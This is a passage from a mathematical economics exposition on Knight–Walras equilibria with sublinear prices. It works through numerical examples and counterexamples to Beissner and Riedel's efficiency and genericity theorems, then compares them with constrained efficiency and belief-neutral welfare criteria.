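For the converse, suppose that ψ and (cᵢ) form both kinds of equilibrium. In an Arrow–Debreu equilibrium, any good left over has a price of zero, so the values of the trades add up to zero in every state: Σᵢ ξᵢ = 0. Now take any prior Q in 𝒫. The sublinear budget constraint gives

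E_Q[ξᵢ] ≤ 𝔼[ξᵢ] ≤ 0 for every agent i.

These expected values add up to E_Q[0] = 0. None of them is positive, so E_Q[ξᵢ] = 0 for every agent. Since Q was arbitrary, ξᵢ lies in L.

Anna and Ben's economy can illustrate both outcomes. We split the dry year into the two kinds of drought, states 2 and 3, and let Anna's endowment be (10, 1, 1) and Ben's (2, 5, 5). Both maximise expected logarithmic utility with the probabilities (½, ¼, ¼). With linear prices and ψ = (1, 2, 2), each of them consumes (6, 3, 3). The value of Anna's trade is (−4, 4, 4) and that of Ben's is (4, −4, −4). Each trade has the same value in both kinds of drought, so uncertainty about how often each kind occurs does not affect its expected value, and the Arrow–Debreu equilibrium remains an equilibrium. By contrast, when the probability of a wet year itself was uncertain, the same exchange of wet-year for dry-year grain cost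 each of them 0.8.

If we now move half a sack, so that Anna starts with (10, 1.5, 0.5) and Ben with (2, 4.5, 5.5), the linear equilibrium has the same prices and consumption as before. But the value of Anna's trade is now (−4, 3, 5), with a mean of ½ − 2q. This mean is zero at q = ¼ but 0.1 at q = 0.2, so the trade costs 0.1 under sublinear prices. Ben's trade also costs 0.1, because the prior that makes it most expensive has q = 0.3, so neither of them can still afford (6, 3, 3).

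### The same linear prices with other state prices

Linear prices depend only on the product of probability and state price, so the same Arrow–Debreu equilibrium has a different state price ψ for each prior. The theorem's test applies to one prior and its ψ at a time, and an equilibrium can fail the test with one such pair but pass with another.

In the economy with the shifted half-sack, the product of prior probability and state price is ½ in every state. The prior (½, 3/16, 5/16) gives these products if ψ = (1, 8/3, 8/5). At these state prices, the value of Anna's trade is (−4, 4, 4), which lies in L. If q runs from 0.2 to 0.3, the allocation in which both consume (6, 3, 3) is still not a Knight–Walras equilibrium, because 3/16 is outside that range and no other prior equalises the two dry-year values. Widening the range to 0.15–0.35 makes this Arrow–Debreu equilibrium a Knight–Walras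 equilibrium too, because the set of priors then allows state prices that make up for the difference between Anna's two dry-year trades.

To find out whether an Arrow–Debreu allocation is still an equilibrium under sublinear prices, we therefore have to try every prior in 𝒫. This also affects how often the two kinds of equilibrium coincide across economies.

### A misreading of the abstract

The second half of the proof uses the Arrow–Debreu equilibrium only to show that the values of the trades sum to zero in every state. Exact clearing also implies this, so in every Knight–Walras equilibrium with exact clearing, the value of each agent's trade lies in L and has mean zero under every prior.

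This agrees with the earlier formula for the surplus, which is zero only if nobody overpays under any prior. With two agents, Ben's trade is the reverse of Anna's, so if both trades cost zero under their least favourable priors, the value of Anna's trade at the state prices must have mean zero under every prior. If 𝒫 is full-dimensional, that value must also be constant across states, and therefore zero in each. Exact clearing then rules out any trade when state prices are positive.

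Beissner and Riedel's theorem starts from an Arrow–Debreu equilibrium and determines whether it is also a Knight–Walras equilibrium, which depends on whether the value of every agent's net trade is ambiguity-free in mean. Meeting this condition does not make a Knight–Walras equilibrium an Arrow–Debreu equilibrium, and therefore efficient, because every Knight–Walras equilibrium with exact clearing meets it, including inefficient ones. Yet according to the abstract of the published article, the two kinds of equilibrium are the same "if and only if" the condition holds. The abstract of the 2016 version, *Knight–Walras Equilibria*, has "only if", which is correct. In his lecture slides, Riedel asks when the two kinds of equilibrium are the same, but then states the theorem for a given Arrow–Debreu equilibrium.

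Carla and David's economy is a counterexample to the misreading. Their endowments are (1/3, 2/3) and (2/3, 1/3), and both maximise expected logarithmic utility with equal probabilities. The market prices plans with ψ = (1, 1) and every p from 0.3 to 0.7. Carla would like more in state 1. A unit there costs her 0.7, and she gets only 0.3 for each unit she sells in state 2, so she would have to give up 2⅓ units for one. At her endowment she would give up at most two. The same holds for David with the states reversed, so neither trades. This is a Knight–Walras equilibrium with exact clearing, and the value of each trade is zero, which lies in L. But both would be better off with (½, ½), so by the first welfare theorem the endowments are not an Arrow–Debreu equilibrium at any linear prices. Economies with three states can have equilibria of this kind in which people do trade.

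Beissner and Riedel's first-order condition for equilibrium explains the difference. Suppose utility functions are concave and everyone consumes something in every state. Agent i's plan is then optimal if some prior Pᵢ, among those that make i's trade most expensive, makes the products ψPᵢ proportional to one of i's subjective beliefs at cᵢ. If the value of the trade lies in L, all priors make it equally expensive, so any member of 𝒫 can serve as Pᵢ. An Arrow–Debreu equilibrium with the same ψ requires one prior that works for everybody. In the example, Carla's subjective belief gives state 1 probability 2/3 and David's gives it 1/3. Both probabilities are between 0.3 and 0.7, but because they differ, no single prior works for both agents.

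When utility is smooth, each agent has a single subjective belief, and an interior allocation is efficient exactly when all agents have the same belief. A Knight–Walras equilibrium with exact clearing and positive consumption is then an Arrow–Debreu equilibrium exactly when it is efficient.

### Crisp acts and unambiguous acts

A plan can be ambiguity-free in mean even though the probability of every outcome is uncertain. *Rational preferences under ambiguity* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Ghirardato and colleagues, 2011) gives an example with the priors (1/3, 1/4, 5/12) and (1/4, 5/12, 1/3) and all their averages. For this set, L contains the plans with x₁ + x₃ = 2x₂. One of them is (1, 4, 7), whose mean is 4.25 under every prior, although the chance of receiving 1 ranges from a quarter to a third. Rearranging the same amounts across states can make the mean depend on the prior. For example, (4, 7,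 1) has a mean of 3.5 under the first prior and 4.25 under the second.

A stricter definition would require each outcome to have the same probability under all priors. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call an act (their term for a plan) unambiguous if this holds for every utility level it can deliver. In their example, only acts that deliver the same utility in every state qualify, because only the certain and the impossible event have known probabilities.

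This stricter notion is stronger than that of "crisp acts", although a footnote in Beissner and Riedel's preprint attributes it to Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci under that name. *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude* (Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci, 2002) calls an act crisp if it cannot hedge any other act, meaning that a person who is indifferent between two acts must remain indifferent after mixing each of them with the crisp one in the same proportion. The paper proves that an act is crisp exactly when it has the same expected utility under every prior. Crispness is therefore a property of preferences that corresponds to being ambiguity-free in mean, and a crisp act's failure to hedge corresponds to the additivity of the price 𝔼 for plans in L.

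The two properties still differ for anyone who is risk-averse, because crispness depends on utility, while being ambiguity-free in mean depends on quantities. Under the priors above, the plan (1, 2, 4) is crisp for a person with logarithmic utility, because ln 1 + ln 4 = 2 ln 2, but its mean in sacks is 2.5 under one prior and about 2.42 under the other. The plan (1, 4, 7) is ambiguity-free in mean but not crisp for this person. The sets of priors also have different origins. Ghirardato and colleagues infer theirs from one person's choices, so two people facing the same problem can have different sets, while 𝒫 is information that everyone in the market shares.

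The condition on means is the right one for the equivalence theorem, because a budget constraint depends on a trade only through its expected values. Under the same priors, a trade with the value (−13, −1, 11) has mean zero throughout 𝒫. The agent can therefore afford it at both sublinear and linear prices, even though the probability of gaining 11 ranges from 1/3 to 5/12. A theorem that required unambiguous trade values would wrongly exclude Arrow–Debreu equilibria with such trades.

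## Why and how often are the equilibria Pareto inefficient?

When the market uses every p from 0.3 to 0.7 to price plans, Carla and David keep their uneven endowments, although both would gain from sharing equally. The first welfare theorem rules out such an outcome under linear prices, so some step of its proof must fail when prices are sublinear.

### Where the welfare proof breaks

Suppose that every agent prefers another feasible allocation (dᵢ) to the equilibrium, and write ηᵢ = ψ(dᵢ − eᵢ) for the value of agent i's trade from eᵢ to dᵢ. As in the proof for linear prices, no agent can afford their trade, so every 𝔼[ηᵢ] is positive, but the total trade costs zero or less.

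Under a single prior, the cost of the total equals the sum of the costs, and these two facts contradict each other. Subadditivity gives only

𝔼[Σᵢ ηᵢ] ≤ Σᵢ 𝔼[ηᵢ],

and nothing prevents the left-hand side from being zero while the right-hand side is positive.

With two agents and nothing left over, η₂ = −η₁, so the two costs add up to 𝔼[η₁] + 𝔼[−η₁]. This is the bid–ask spread on the first agent's trade. Sublinear prices can therefore stop two people from making a mutually beneficial trade only if that trade has a spread. (Surplus is a second source of inefficiency, because people would be better off eating it. The equilibria in this section all clear exactly, so the spread is the only cause.)

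### An inefficient equilibrium in which people trade

Carla and David do not trade at all, but an equilibrium can also be inefficient after substantial trade. Economy A has the same three states and priors (½, q, ½ − q) as the earlier drought example, with q ranging from 0.2 to 0.3. Ella and Finn both maximise expected logarithmic utility with the belief (½, ¼, ¼), so they agree on the probabilities and are not averse to ambiguity, and the uncertainty affects them only through prices.

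| | Wet year | Spring drought | Summer drought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ella's endowment | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Finn's endowment | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| State price ψ | 0.96 | 1 | 1 |
| Ella's consumption | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Finn's consumption | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Value of Ella's trade | 0.24 | −0.24 | −0.24 |

The value of Ella's trade has mean zero for every q, so both can afford their plans. Ella's plan is also her best choice. Suppose first that she faces linear prices with q = 0.2. The products of probability and state price are then 0.48, 0.2 and 0.3, and her endowment is worth 0.12 + 0.168 + 0.192 = 0.48. With logarithmic utility, she spends half of this on wet years and a quarter on each kind of drought, which buys her plan of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4. Her actual budget set is smaller but still contains this plan, so it is her best choice there too. The same calculation with q = 0.3 gives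 Finn's plan.

Ella sells grain from both kinds of drought for grain in wet years, but she still has 0.2 more in a spring drought than in a summer drought. To narrow that gap, she would have to sell spring-drought grain at 0.2 and buy summer-drought grain at 0.3, giving up 1½ units of the first for each unit of the second. At (0.6, 0.4), this is exactly the rate at which she stops wanting to trade. Finn has the opposite gap and faces the same rate in the other direction.

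If a planner now offered each of them half a unit in every state, Ella's trade would be worth (0.24, −0.34, −0.14). Its mean is 0.05 − 0.2q, so it would cost her 0.01, the value at q = 0.2. Finn's trade has a mean of 0.2q − 0.05 and would also cost 0.01, the value at q = 0.3. Both find the offer too expensive, even though the two trades cancel out and would make both of them better off.

The loss is small in this case. Before trading, Ella valued her plan at 0.428 certain units, and Finn valued his at 0.424. In equilibrium, each values their plan at 0.495 certain units, and the planner's offer would give each of them 0.5. Trade therefore achieves about 93 per cent of the gain from equal full insurance.

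The loss also falls almost entirely on Finn. With linear prices and the single prior (½, ¼, ¼), Ella would get 0.495 units for certain and Finn 0.505. Sublinear prices leave Finn about 0.010 units worse off and Ella less than 0.0001. Each of them goes short in one drought and has extra in the other, which makes dry-year grain more valuable to both on average, because the shortage hurts more than the extra helps. Wet-year grain therefore becomes 4 per cent cheaper relative to dry-year grain. Ella buys wet-year grain, so the discount makes up for almost everything she loses by being uninsured.

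### Effective pricing measures

Ella chooses as if q were 0.2 and Finn as if it were 0.3, although both use ¼ when they judge how good a plan is. Beissner and Riedel describe this with a counterpart to subjective beliefs. For a trade ξ, the set of effective pricing measures is

φ_Ψ(ξ) = { Q : E_Q[ξ] ≥ E_Q[η] for every trade η with Ψ(η) ≤ Ψ(ξ) }.

Q belongs to this set if no trade that costs the same or less has a higher expected value under Q. Subjective beliefs play the same role for preferences.

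The effective pricing measures are easy to calculate. They are the products ψP, scaled to add up to one, for those priors P in 𝒫 at which ξ is most expensive. To check that every such Q = λψP belongs to the set, take any trade η that costs no more than ξ. Then

E_Q[η] = λE_P[ψη] ≤ λΨ(η) ≤ λΨ(ξ) = λE_P[ψξ] = E_Q[ξ].

To prove the converse, Beissner and Riedel treat the price, with its sign reversed, as the utility of a risk-neutral maxmin agent who values grain in state ω at ψ(ω). They then use Rigotti and colleagues' formula for the subjective beliefs of maxmin agents to show that the set has no other members.

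Anna's prices from earlier, with ψ = (1, 2) and p between 0.4 and 0.6, give the following:

| Trade (wet, dry) | Most expensive prior | Effective pricing measures |
|---|---|---|
| (−4, +2) | p = 0.4 | (1/4, 3/4) |
| (+4, −2) | p = 0.6 | (3/7, 4/7) |
| No trade | every p | wet-year probability anywhere from 1/4 to 3/7 |

The last row reflects the kink in her budget set at the endowment. Many lines touch the set at that corner, and each corresponds to one measure.

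The characterisation theorem combines the two concepts. Suppose utility functions are concave and strictly monotone, and take a feasible allocation in which everyone consumes something in every state. Then ψ and (cᵢ) form a Knight–Walras equilibrium exactly when 𝔼[ψ(cᵢ − eᵢ)] = 0 and

πᵢ(cᵢ) ∩ φ_Ψ(cᵢ − eᵢ) ≠ ∅

for every agent i. Beissner and Riedel leave the budget equation out of their statement and presumably take it for granted, but the theorem is false without it. Under linear prices every trade has the same effective pricing measure, so any division of a constant total into constant plans could pass as an equilibrium, whoever owned the goods to begin with.

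To show that these conditions are sufficient, let Q belong to both sets and suppose agent i prefers d to cᵢ. Then d has a strictly higher expected value under Q, by the same argument as in the test for efficiency. If d were affordable, its trade would cost no more than the trade to cᵢ. Since Q is an effective pricing measure, the expected value of d under Q would then be no higher than that of cᵢ, which is a contradiction. So d is not affordable. Conversely, if cᵢ is the best affordable plan, a hyperplane separates the convex set of preferred plans from the convex budget set, which gives a Q that belongs to both sets.

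In economy A, Ella's subjective belief at her equilibrium plan is (24/49, 10/49, 15/49), which is ψP for q = 0.2 after scaling. Finn's is (24/49, 15/49, 10/49), which is ψP for q = 0.3 after scaling. Both beliefs are effective pricing measures because a trade whose value is ambiguity-free in mean has the same price under all priors. But an efficient allocation requires a belief that all agents share, and Ella and Finn share none, so the equilibrium is inefficient.

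### Two theorems about how often this happens

Beissner and Riedel argue that most equilibria are inefficient when there is no aggregate uncertainty. They fix the utility functions and the set 𝒫, which contains more than one prior, and let the endowments vary. Each economy is a list of positive endowments that add up to one unit in every state. With I agents and n states, these lists form a space M with (I − 1)n dimensions, because the others' endowments determine the last agent's.

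Their assumptions are that each agent has the same subjective beliefs at every constant plan, that all these beliefs belong to 𝒫, and that the agents have at least one of them in common. The two theorems then state:

1. The endowments for which some Arrow–Debreu equilibrium, calculated with a prior in 𝒫, is also a Knight–Walras equilibrium form a null set in M.
2. If utility functions are also differentiable at constant plans, the endowments for which some Knight–Walras equilibrium is efficient form a null set in M.

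A null set has no volume, just as a line on a sheet of paper has no area. Endowments drawn at random from M would fall in it with probability zero, and economists call a property "generic" if it fails only on such a set. The second theorem applies to smooth ambiguity preferences and to the multiplier preferences of Hansen and Sargent, which are variational preferences whose penalty depends on a distribution's distance from a reference model. It does not apply to maxmin preferences with several priors, because they have a kink at constant plans.

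The proof of the first theorem starts from an equilibrium of both kinds and takes four steps.

1. As an Arrow–Debreu equilibrium, it is efficient. Without aggregate uncertainty this means full insurance, so every cᵢ is constant.
2. The products ψP are proportional to a belief Q that all agents share. Linear prices depend only on these products, so the state price 1 together with the prior Q gives the same budget sets. Hence 1 and (cᵢ) form an Arrow–Debreu equilibrium for Q.
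3. By the equivalence theorem, the value of each agent's net trade lies in L. At a state price of 1, that value is cᵢ − eᵢ. Since L contains the constant plan cᵢ, it also contains eᵢ.
4. L has fewer dimensions than the space of all plans, so endowments in L form a null set.

For the second theorem, suppose a Knight–Walras equilibrium is efficient. Again everyone has full insurance. Differentiability gives each agent a single belief at constant plans, so they all share the same belief Q. By the characterisation theorem, Q is an effective pricing measure for each agent's trade, so each trade has mean zero under Q. Therefore 1 and (cᵢ) form an Arrow–Debreu equilibrium for Q. The proof refers back to the first theorem for the rest.

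The theorems assume only concave utility, which is slightly too weak, because efficiency implies full insurance only if preferences are strictly convex. Concave utility allows risk-neutral agents with a common belief in 𝒫. For them, every allocation that distributes all the goods is efficient, and keeping the endowments is an equilibrium at ψ = 1 whatever the endowments are, so both theorems would fail for every such economy. The rest of the section assumes strictly concave utility, which removes this case.

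### The step that replaces ψ by 1

The third step of the proof has a more serious problem. The equivalence theorem places the value of the trades in L only if the equilibrium is also a Knight–Walras equilibrium. The proof assumes this for ψ and (cᵢ) but applies the theorem to 1 and (cᵢ).

Under sublinear prices, however, the budget set depends on the products ψP for every prior P in 𝒫. If ψ becomes 1 while 𝒫 stays the same, these products change, and people may no longer be able to afford their plans.

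Economy B shows that this can happen. It is the same as economy A except that Ella's endowment is (0.25, 0.76, 0.72) and Finn's is (0.75, 0.24, 0.28). In the Arrow–Debreu equilibrium for their shared belief (½, ¼, ¼), each consumes the expected value of their own endowment, 0.495 for Ella and 0.505 for Finn. Multiplying the state price (1, 49/53, 49/45) state by state by the prior with q = 53/196, or about 0.270, gives ½, ¼ and ¼, so this pair supports the same Arrow–Debreu equilibrium as a state price of 1 with q = ¼.

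| | Wet year | Spring drought | Summer drought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ella's net trade | 0.245 | −0.265 | −0.225 |
| Its value at ψ = (1, 1, 1) | 0.245 | −0.265 | −0.225 |
| Its value at ψ = (1, 49/53, 49/45) | 0.245 | −0.245 | −0.245 |

In the last row the values for the two droughts are equal, so the value of the trade lies in L and, by the equivalence theorem, this is a Knight–Walras equilibrium. It is efficient because both people are fully insured. But at ψ = 1, Ella's trade has a mean of 0.01 − 0.04q and costs her 0.002, while Finn's costs him 0.002 at the other end of the range, so the equilibrium is no longer an equilibrium after the replacement. Ella's endowment is also not in L, as the proof concludes, because she owns 0.76 in one kind of drought and 0.72 in the other.

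A single exception would not refute a theorem about null sets, so it matters whether economies close to B behave in the same way. Let Ella own (x, y, z) and Finn the rest. In an efficient equilibrium she must consume x/2 + y/4 + z/4 in every state, and the state price must be proportional to (1, ¼/q, ¼/(½ − q)) for some q in the range, so that its products with that prior match the shared belief. The value of her trade must also be the same in both droughts. If t₂ and t₃ are her net trades in the two droughts, this requires

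q = ½ · t₂ / (t₂ + t₃),

and this q lies between 0.2 and 0.3 exactly when

|y − z| ≤ 0.2 · |x − (y + z)/2|.

So an efficient equilibrium exists when Ella's two drought endowments differ by at most a fifth of the difference between her wet-year endowment and her average dry-year endowment. In both economies she has 0.25 in wet years and an average of 0.74 in dry years, so the limit is 0.098. Her two drought endowments differ by 0.04 in economy B, which is within the limit. In economy A they differ by 0.20, so no state price makes that economy's outcome efficient.

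Because economy B is well inside the limit, we can move each of Ella's three amounts up or down by as much as 0.02, adjusting Finn's to match, and an efficient equilibrium still exists. These endowments fill a small cube of positive volume in M, so both theorems are false as stated. If we draw Ella's endowment at random, with each amount uniform between 0 and 1, the chance that the economy has an efficient equilibrium is 4/33, or about 12 per cent. It rises to 22 per cent if q can range from 0.15 to 0.35, because a wider set of priors allows more state prices to support full insurance.

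Economy B also has inefficient equilibria. At a state price of about (0.9984, 1, 1), Ella consumes (0.4952, 0.5152, 0.4752) and Finn consumes the rest, so her consumption still differs by 0.04 between the two droughts. The counterexample refutes the claim that efficient equilibria almost never exist, but leaves open the weaker claim that almost every economy of this kind has at least one inefficient equilibrium.

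The faulty replacement is in the later preprint's proof. *Knight–Walras Equilibria*, the 2016 version, contains only the first theorem, for maxmin agents who all use the full set 𝒫, and derives a state price of 1 differently. Its proof uses the fact that at full insurance the products ψP must be proportional to a member of 𝒫, and concludes that ψ is constant. But that member need not be P. In economy B it is (½, ¼, ¼), while P has q = 0.270. If we give Ella and Finn maxmin preferences over 𝒫, the same prices and plans still form an equilibrium, so economy B is a counterexample to the 2016 theorem too.

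The abstract of the published article still calls inefficiencies "generic" when there is no aggregate uncertainty, and mentions no condition on 𝒫. Riedel's 2025 lectures, which cite the published article, also state both theorems without such a condition. Economy B is a counterexample to any version that allows two agents and every 𝒫 with more than one prior.

### Conditions under which the conclusion holds

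If 𝒫 is full-dimensional, both theorems are correct, and the proof does not need to change the state price. An efficient equilibrium leaves none of the total endowment unused, since every agent always wants more. Markets therefore clear exactly, so the value of each agent's trade lies in L and has mean zero. Here that makes it zero in every state, so nobody trades. The endowments must then already be efficient, so every agent owns a constant plan. The set of such endowments has dimension I − 1, while M has dimension (I − 1)n, so it is a null set.

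This argument covers the first theorem because an Arrow–Debreu equilibrium is always efficient. It does not use differentiability, so it also extends the second theorem to maxmin agents. With two states, every 𝒫 with more than one prior is full-dimensional. Carla and David's economy is therefore typical of its kind, and an exception like economy B needs at least three states.

It also needs few agents. In economy B, the value of a trade is the same in both droughts if the ratio of the two drought trades, t₂/t₃, equals ψ₃/ψ₂. Ella's and Finn's trades are equal and opposite, so they have the same ratio and one state price works for both. A third person's trades would have a different ratio unless the endowments happened to produce the same one.

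We can make this precise by counting dimensions. Let k be the dimension of 𝒫, and suppose the agents have exactly one belief in common at constant plans. An economy with an efficient equilibrium is then determined by three choices: a prior P, which has k dimensions; a constant plan for each of I − 1 agents, which has one dimension each; and the value of each of their trades, which lies in L, has mean zero, and so has n − k − 1 dimensions. The total is

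k + (I − 1)(n − k) = (I − 1)n − (I − 2)k.

With two agents this equals the dimension of M, so the count does not rule out a set with positive volume. With three or more agents it is smaller, so the set is null. The second theorem is therefore correct for three or more agents, whatever the shape of 𝒫. The first theorem also covers maxmin agents, who may have many beliefs in common. Choosing one of these beliefs can add as many as k dimensions, so the count shows that the set is null only for four or more agents.

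Real markets have far more than four participants, so the error matters less for them than for the two-person examples economists often use. But even if the efficient economies form a null set, the losses in the others may be small. In an economy with many agents whose drought trades have nearly the same ratio, the equilibrium may come close to full insurance, and neither theorem measures how far it falls short.

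### When people disagree about the odds

Both theorems assume that the agents share at least one belief. If they share none, Pareto efficiency requires them to bet against each other, and it is less obvious that a market should help them do that.

Suppose Ella and Finn each own half a unit in every state, but Ella is sure that q = 0.2 and Finn is sure that q = 0.3. At linear prices with ψ = 1 and q = ¼, Ella moves to (0.5, 0.4, 0.6) and Finn to (0.5, 0.6, 0.4). Each expects to gain, and the outcome is efficient by their own beliefs, although they started with full insurance and at least one of them is wrong. If the market instead uses every q from 0.2 to 0.3, Ella receives 0.2 for spring-drought grain and pays 0.3 for summer-drought grain. These prices equal her own probabilities, so she sees no gain in trading, and neither does Finn. Both stay fully insured, which is inefficient by the usual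 definition.

Beißner and Riedel (2025), in *Belief-neutral efficiency in financial markets*, use such cases to argue for nonlinear prices. They judge outcomes by a standard that does not depend on whose beliefs are right. Arrow–Debreu equilibria generally fail this standard, while equilibria with nonlinear prices for ambiguous contracts satisfy a modified first welfare theorem. Suitable transaction costs on ambiguous assets have the same effect. They also find that such prices can curb betting without hindering legitimate hedging. This cannot be true of every hedge under the sublinear prices of economy A, because Ella and Finn agree on the odds there and still cannot afford to insure each other against the two kinds of drought.

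## In what restricted sense are they efficient?

A planner who could move goods freely would let Ella and Finn share equally. Beissner and Riedel consider a planner who may reallocate goods only if every agent's trade has the same value under all priors. This planner can never make everyone better off than in a Knight–Walras equilibrium.

Given a state price ψ and a set of priors 𝒫, a feasible allocation (cᵢ) is uncertainty-neutral efficient if there is no other feasible allocation (dᵢ) with

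ψ(dᵢ − eᵢ) ∈ L and Uᵢ(dᵢ) > Uᵢ(cᵢ) for every agent i.

Beissner and Riedel give two reasons for the restriction. An auctioneer may want rules that do not depend on which prior is right. If the agents instead negotiate among themselves, the buyer and the seller of a claim usually worry about different priors. *Knight–Walras Equilibria* calls a reallocation "uncontested" if its value is the same under all the priors.

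The proof repairs the step of the first welfare theorem that fails under sublinear prices. Let ψ and (cᵢ) form a Knight–Walras equilibrium, and suppose that everyone prefers a permitted allocation (dᵢ). Write ηᵢ = ψ(dᵢ − eᵢ). Nobody could afford dᵢ, so 𝔼[ηᵢ] > 0 for every agent. Since ηᵢ lies in L, any single prior P gives it the same expected value, so E_P[ηᵢ] > 0 as well. Expected values under P add up, and therefore

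0 < Σᵢ E_P[ηᵢ] = E_P[ψ Σᵢ(dᵢ − eᵢ)] ≤ 0,

where the last inequality holds because (dᵢ) is feasible. This is a contradiction.

### How much can the planner do?

In economy A, with ψ = (0.96, 1, 1), the planner may exchange wet-year grain for dry-year grain as long as the amount is the same in both kinds of drought. Such an exchange can move Ella and Finn from their endowments to the equilibrium, which both prefer, so the endowments fail the test at this ψ. The planner cannot move them to equal full insurance, because that would take more from Ella in a spring drought than in a summer drought. The market has already achieved all the gains from trading wet-year grain for dry-year grain, and the planner is not allowed to make the trades that would achieve the remaining gains.

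If 𝒫 is full-dimensional, L contains only constants, so the planner can only give each agent a trade that has the same value kᵢ in every state. Feasibility requires these values to add up to zero or less, so at least one agent has kᵢ ≤ 0 and receives no more than their endowment in any state. Every feasible allocation that leaves nobody worse off than at the start therefore passes the test.

The example of Carla and David shows how weak this test is. With expected logarithmic utility and equal odds, each values their endowment the same as about 0.471 units for certain. Keeping the endowments passes the test, as does giving each of them half a unit in both states, or even giving each 0.48 in both states and throwing away the remaining 0.04. So when 𝒫 is full-dimensional, the theorem implies only that people who can keep their endowments will not accept anything worse.

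An equilibrium can also waste resources. With maxmin preferences and p between 0.4 and 0.6, one equilibrium of this economy gives each person 7/15 in both states and leaves 1/15 unused. Sharing the surplus would give each of them ½. But under the definition, trades start from the endowments, and Carla's trade from (1/3, 2/3) to (½, ½) has a mean of (2p − 1)/6, which depends on the prior, so the planner is not allowed to make it. Measured from her equilibrium consumption, the change is 1/30 more in each state, which has the same mean under every prior. When markets clear exactly, the starting point makes no difference, because the value of each equilibrium trade already lies in L.

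The permitted trades also depend on ψ, so the test can differ between two equilibria of the same economy. An allocation can therefore be uncertainty-neutral efficient even though everyone prefers another equilibrium. Economy B has an efficient equilibrium at ψ = (1, 49/53, 49/45) and an inefficient one at about (0.9984, 1, 1). Both Ella and Finn prefer the efficient one, although Ella gains less than 0.00001 certain units and Finn only about 0.0004. The inefficient equilibrium still passes the test because, at its own prices, the move to full insurance has a disputed value.

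### Constrained efficiency in incomplete markets

Economists faced a similar problem with incomplete markets, where people can trade only a limited list of assets. Full efficiency is too much to expect there, so they restrict the planner to the same trades. An allocation is constrained efficient if it meets two conditions:

1. Every agent's trade lies in the span of the assets, which means that some portfolio delivers it.
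2. No other feasible allocation with trades in the span makes everyone better off.

A Knight–Walras equilibrium with exact clearing is also an equilibrium of an incomplete market with linear prices. Sublinear prices are linear on the set M of trades x for which ψx lies in L, and every agent's equilibrium trade lies in M. Suppose a market's assets span exactly M. Anything in M that an agent could afford in this market was also affordable at the sublinear prices, so the agent makes the same choice. In economy A, two assets are enough. One delivers a sack in wet years and costs 0.48, and the other delivers a sack in either kind of drought and costs 0.50. Unlike the assets in an incomplete market, which are given at the start, M depends on the equilibrium ψ.

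Uncertainty-neutral efficiency, Beissner and Riedel's notion, is weaker than constrained efficiency for a market in which M is the span, because it does not impose the first condition. Every constrained efficient allocation satisfies the second condition and is therefore uncertainty-neutral efficient, but the equilibrium that leaves 1/15 over meets only the second condition. Beissner and Riedel acknowledge that they do not impose the first condition, but mistakenly conclude that their notion is the "stronger" requirement. Dropping that condition makes their theorem more general, since it then covers equilibria with a surplus. Under exact clearing the first condition holds anyway and the two notions agree.

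Wei Ma's *The Existence and Efficiency of General Equilibrium with Incomplete Markets under Knightian Uncertainty* studies incomplete markets in which the uncertainty enters through tastes. Consumers have Bewley's incomplete preferences, each with their own set of priors, and asset prices are linear. There are two dates, several possible states at the second, and fewer assets than states. Ma proves that an equilibrium exists if each person can buy or sell only a limited number of units of each asset. Oliver Hart showed in 1975 that without such a limit an equilibrium may not exist, even with ordinary preferences.

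Ma's efficiency results require a single good in each state. An interior allocation that consumers can reach by trading the available assets is then constrained efficient exactly when one list of asset prices matches every consumer's marginal valuation of the assets under at least one of that consumer's priors. This price list plays the role of the shared belief in Rigotti and colleagues' test. Every equilibrium allocation is constrained efficient, and every interior constrained efficient allocation is an equilibrium if consumers start with it.

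With several goods, the value of an asset that promises a bundle of them depends on their spot prices. A planner who rearranges portfolios changes those prices, and therefore changes what can be achieved with the assets. With one good, this cannot happen because the payoffs are fixed numbers. Economy B has only one good, but the state price ψ causes a similar difficulty there. The definition of uncertainty-neutral efficiency avoids this difficulty by holding ψ fixed.

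Ma also proves that a constrained efficient allocation leaves no surplus. If all trades lie in the span M, so does any surplus, and the planner can divide it equally without leaving M. The argument fails for a Knight–Walras equilibrium with a surplus because the individual trades are not in M.

### When people agree for incompatible reasons

Pareto efficiency is a doubtful ideal when people trade only because they disagree about the odds, as Ella and Finn's bet on the two kinds of drought suggested. The discussion so far has taken it as the ideal and treated the restriction on the planner as a concession.

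Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, compare two mathematically identical trades. In the first, one person prefers apples and the other bananas, and they swap. In the second, two risk-neutral people each own a dollar and bet it on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. One thinks the chance is 2/3 and the other 1/3, so each expects to end up with $1.33. Both trades are Pareto improvements, but only the second requires someone to be mistaken, because tastes can't be wrong and at least one of the two probabilities must be.

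Banning all trade between people who disagree would go too far, because some trades do not depend on the disagreement. Suppose a computer scientist has an idea that will earn $10 million if it succeeds and lose $1 million if it fails. She gives it a 90 per cent chance of success but cannot bear the risk. A risk-neutral investor gives it only 30 per cent but will put up the $1 million for half the profit. Both would still want the deal if he shared her belief.

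Gilboa and colleagues turn this into a definition. One allocation no-betting-Pareto dominates another if everyone affected prefers it under their own beliefs, and there is also a single belief under which they all would. This belief need not be anyone's actual one, or even lie between them, because when some beliefs must be wrong, all of them may be. If people start with certain amounts and do not like risk for its own sake, a pure bet always fails the second condition. Each person would have to expect a gain under the shared belief, but the gains cannot add up to more than zero.

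Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, go further and set aside people's preferences under their own beliefs. They call an allocation belief-neutral inefficient if, under every weighted average of the agents' beliefs, some alternative would help somebody and hurt nobody. The alternative may differ from belief to belief. Their example is a bet between Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson about the filling of a pillow, which they had to cut open to settle the bet. Each was 90 per cent sure of being right. The loser would pay the winner $100, and the winner would spend $50 of it on a new pillow. Each expected to gain $35, although together they were certain to lose $50. The bet is belief-neutral inefficient because, under any of these beliefs, both would do better with a suitable transfer of money that left the pillow intact. The no-betting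 criterion cannot rank the bet below leaving the pillow alone, because both men wanted to bet.

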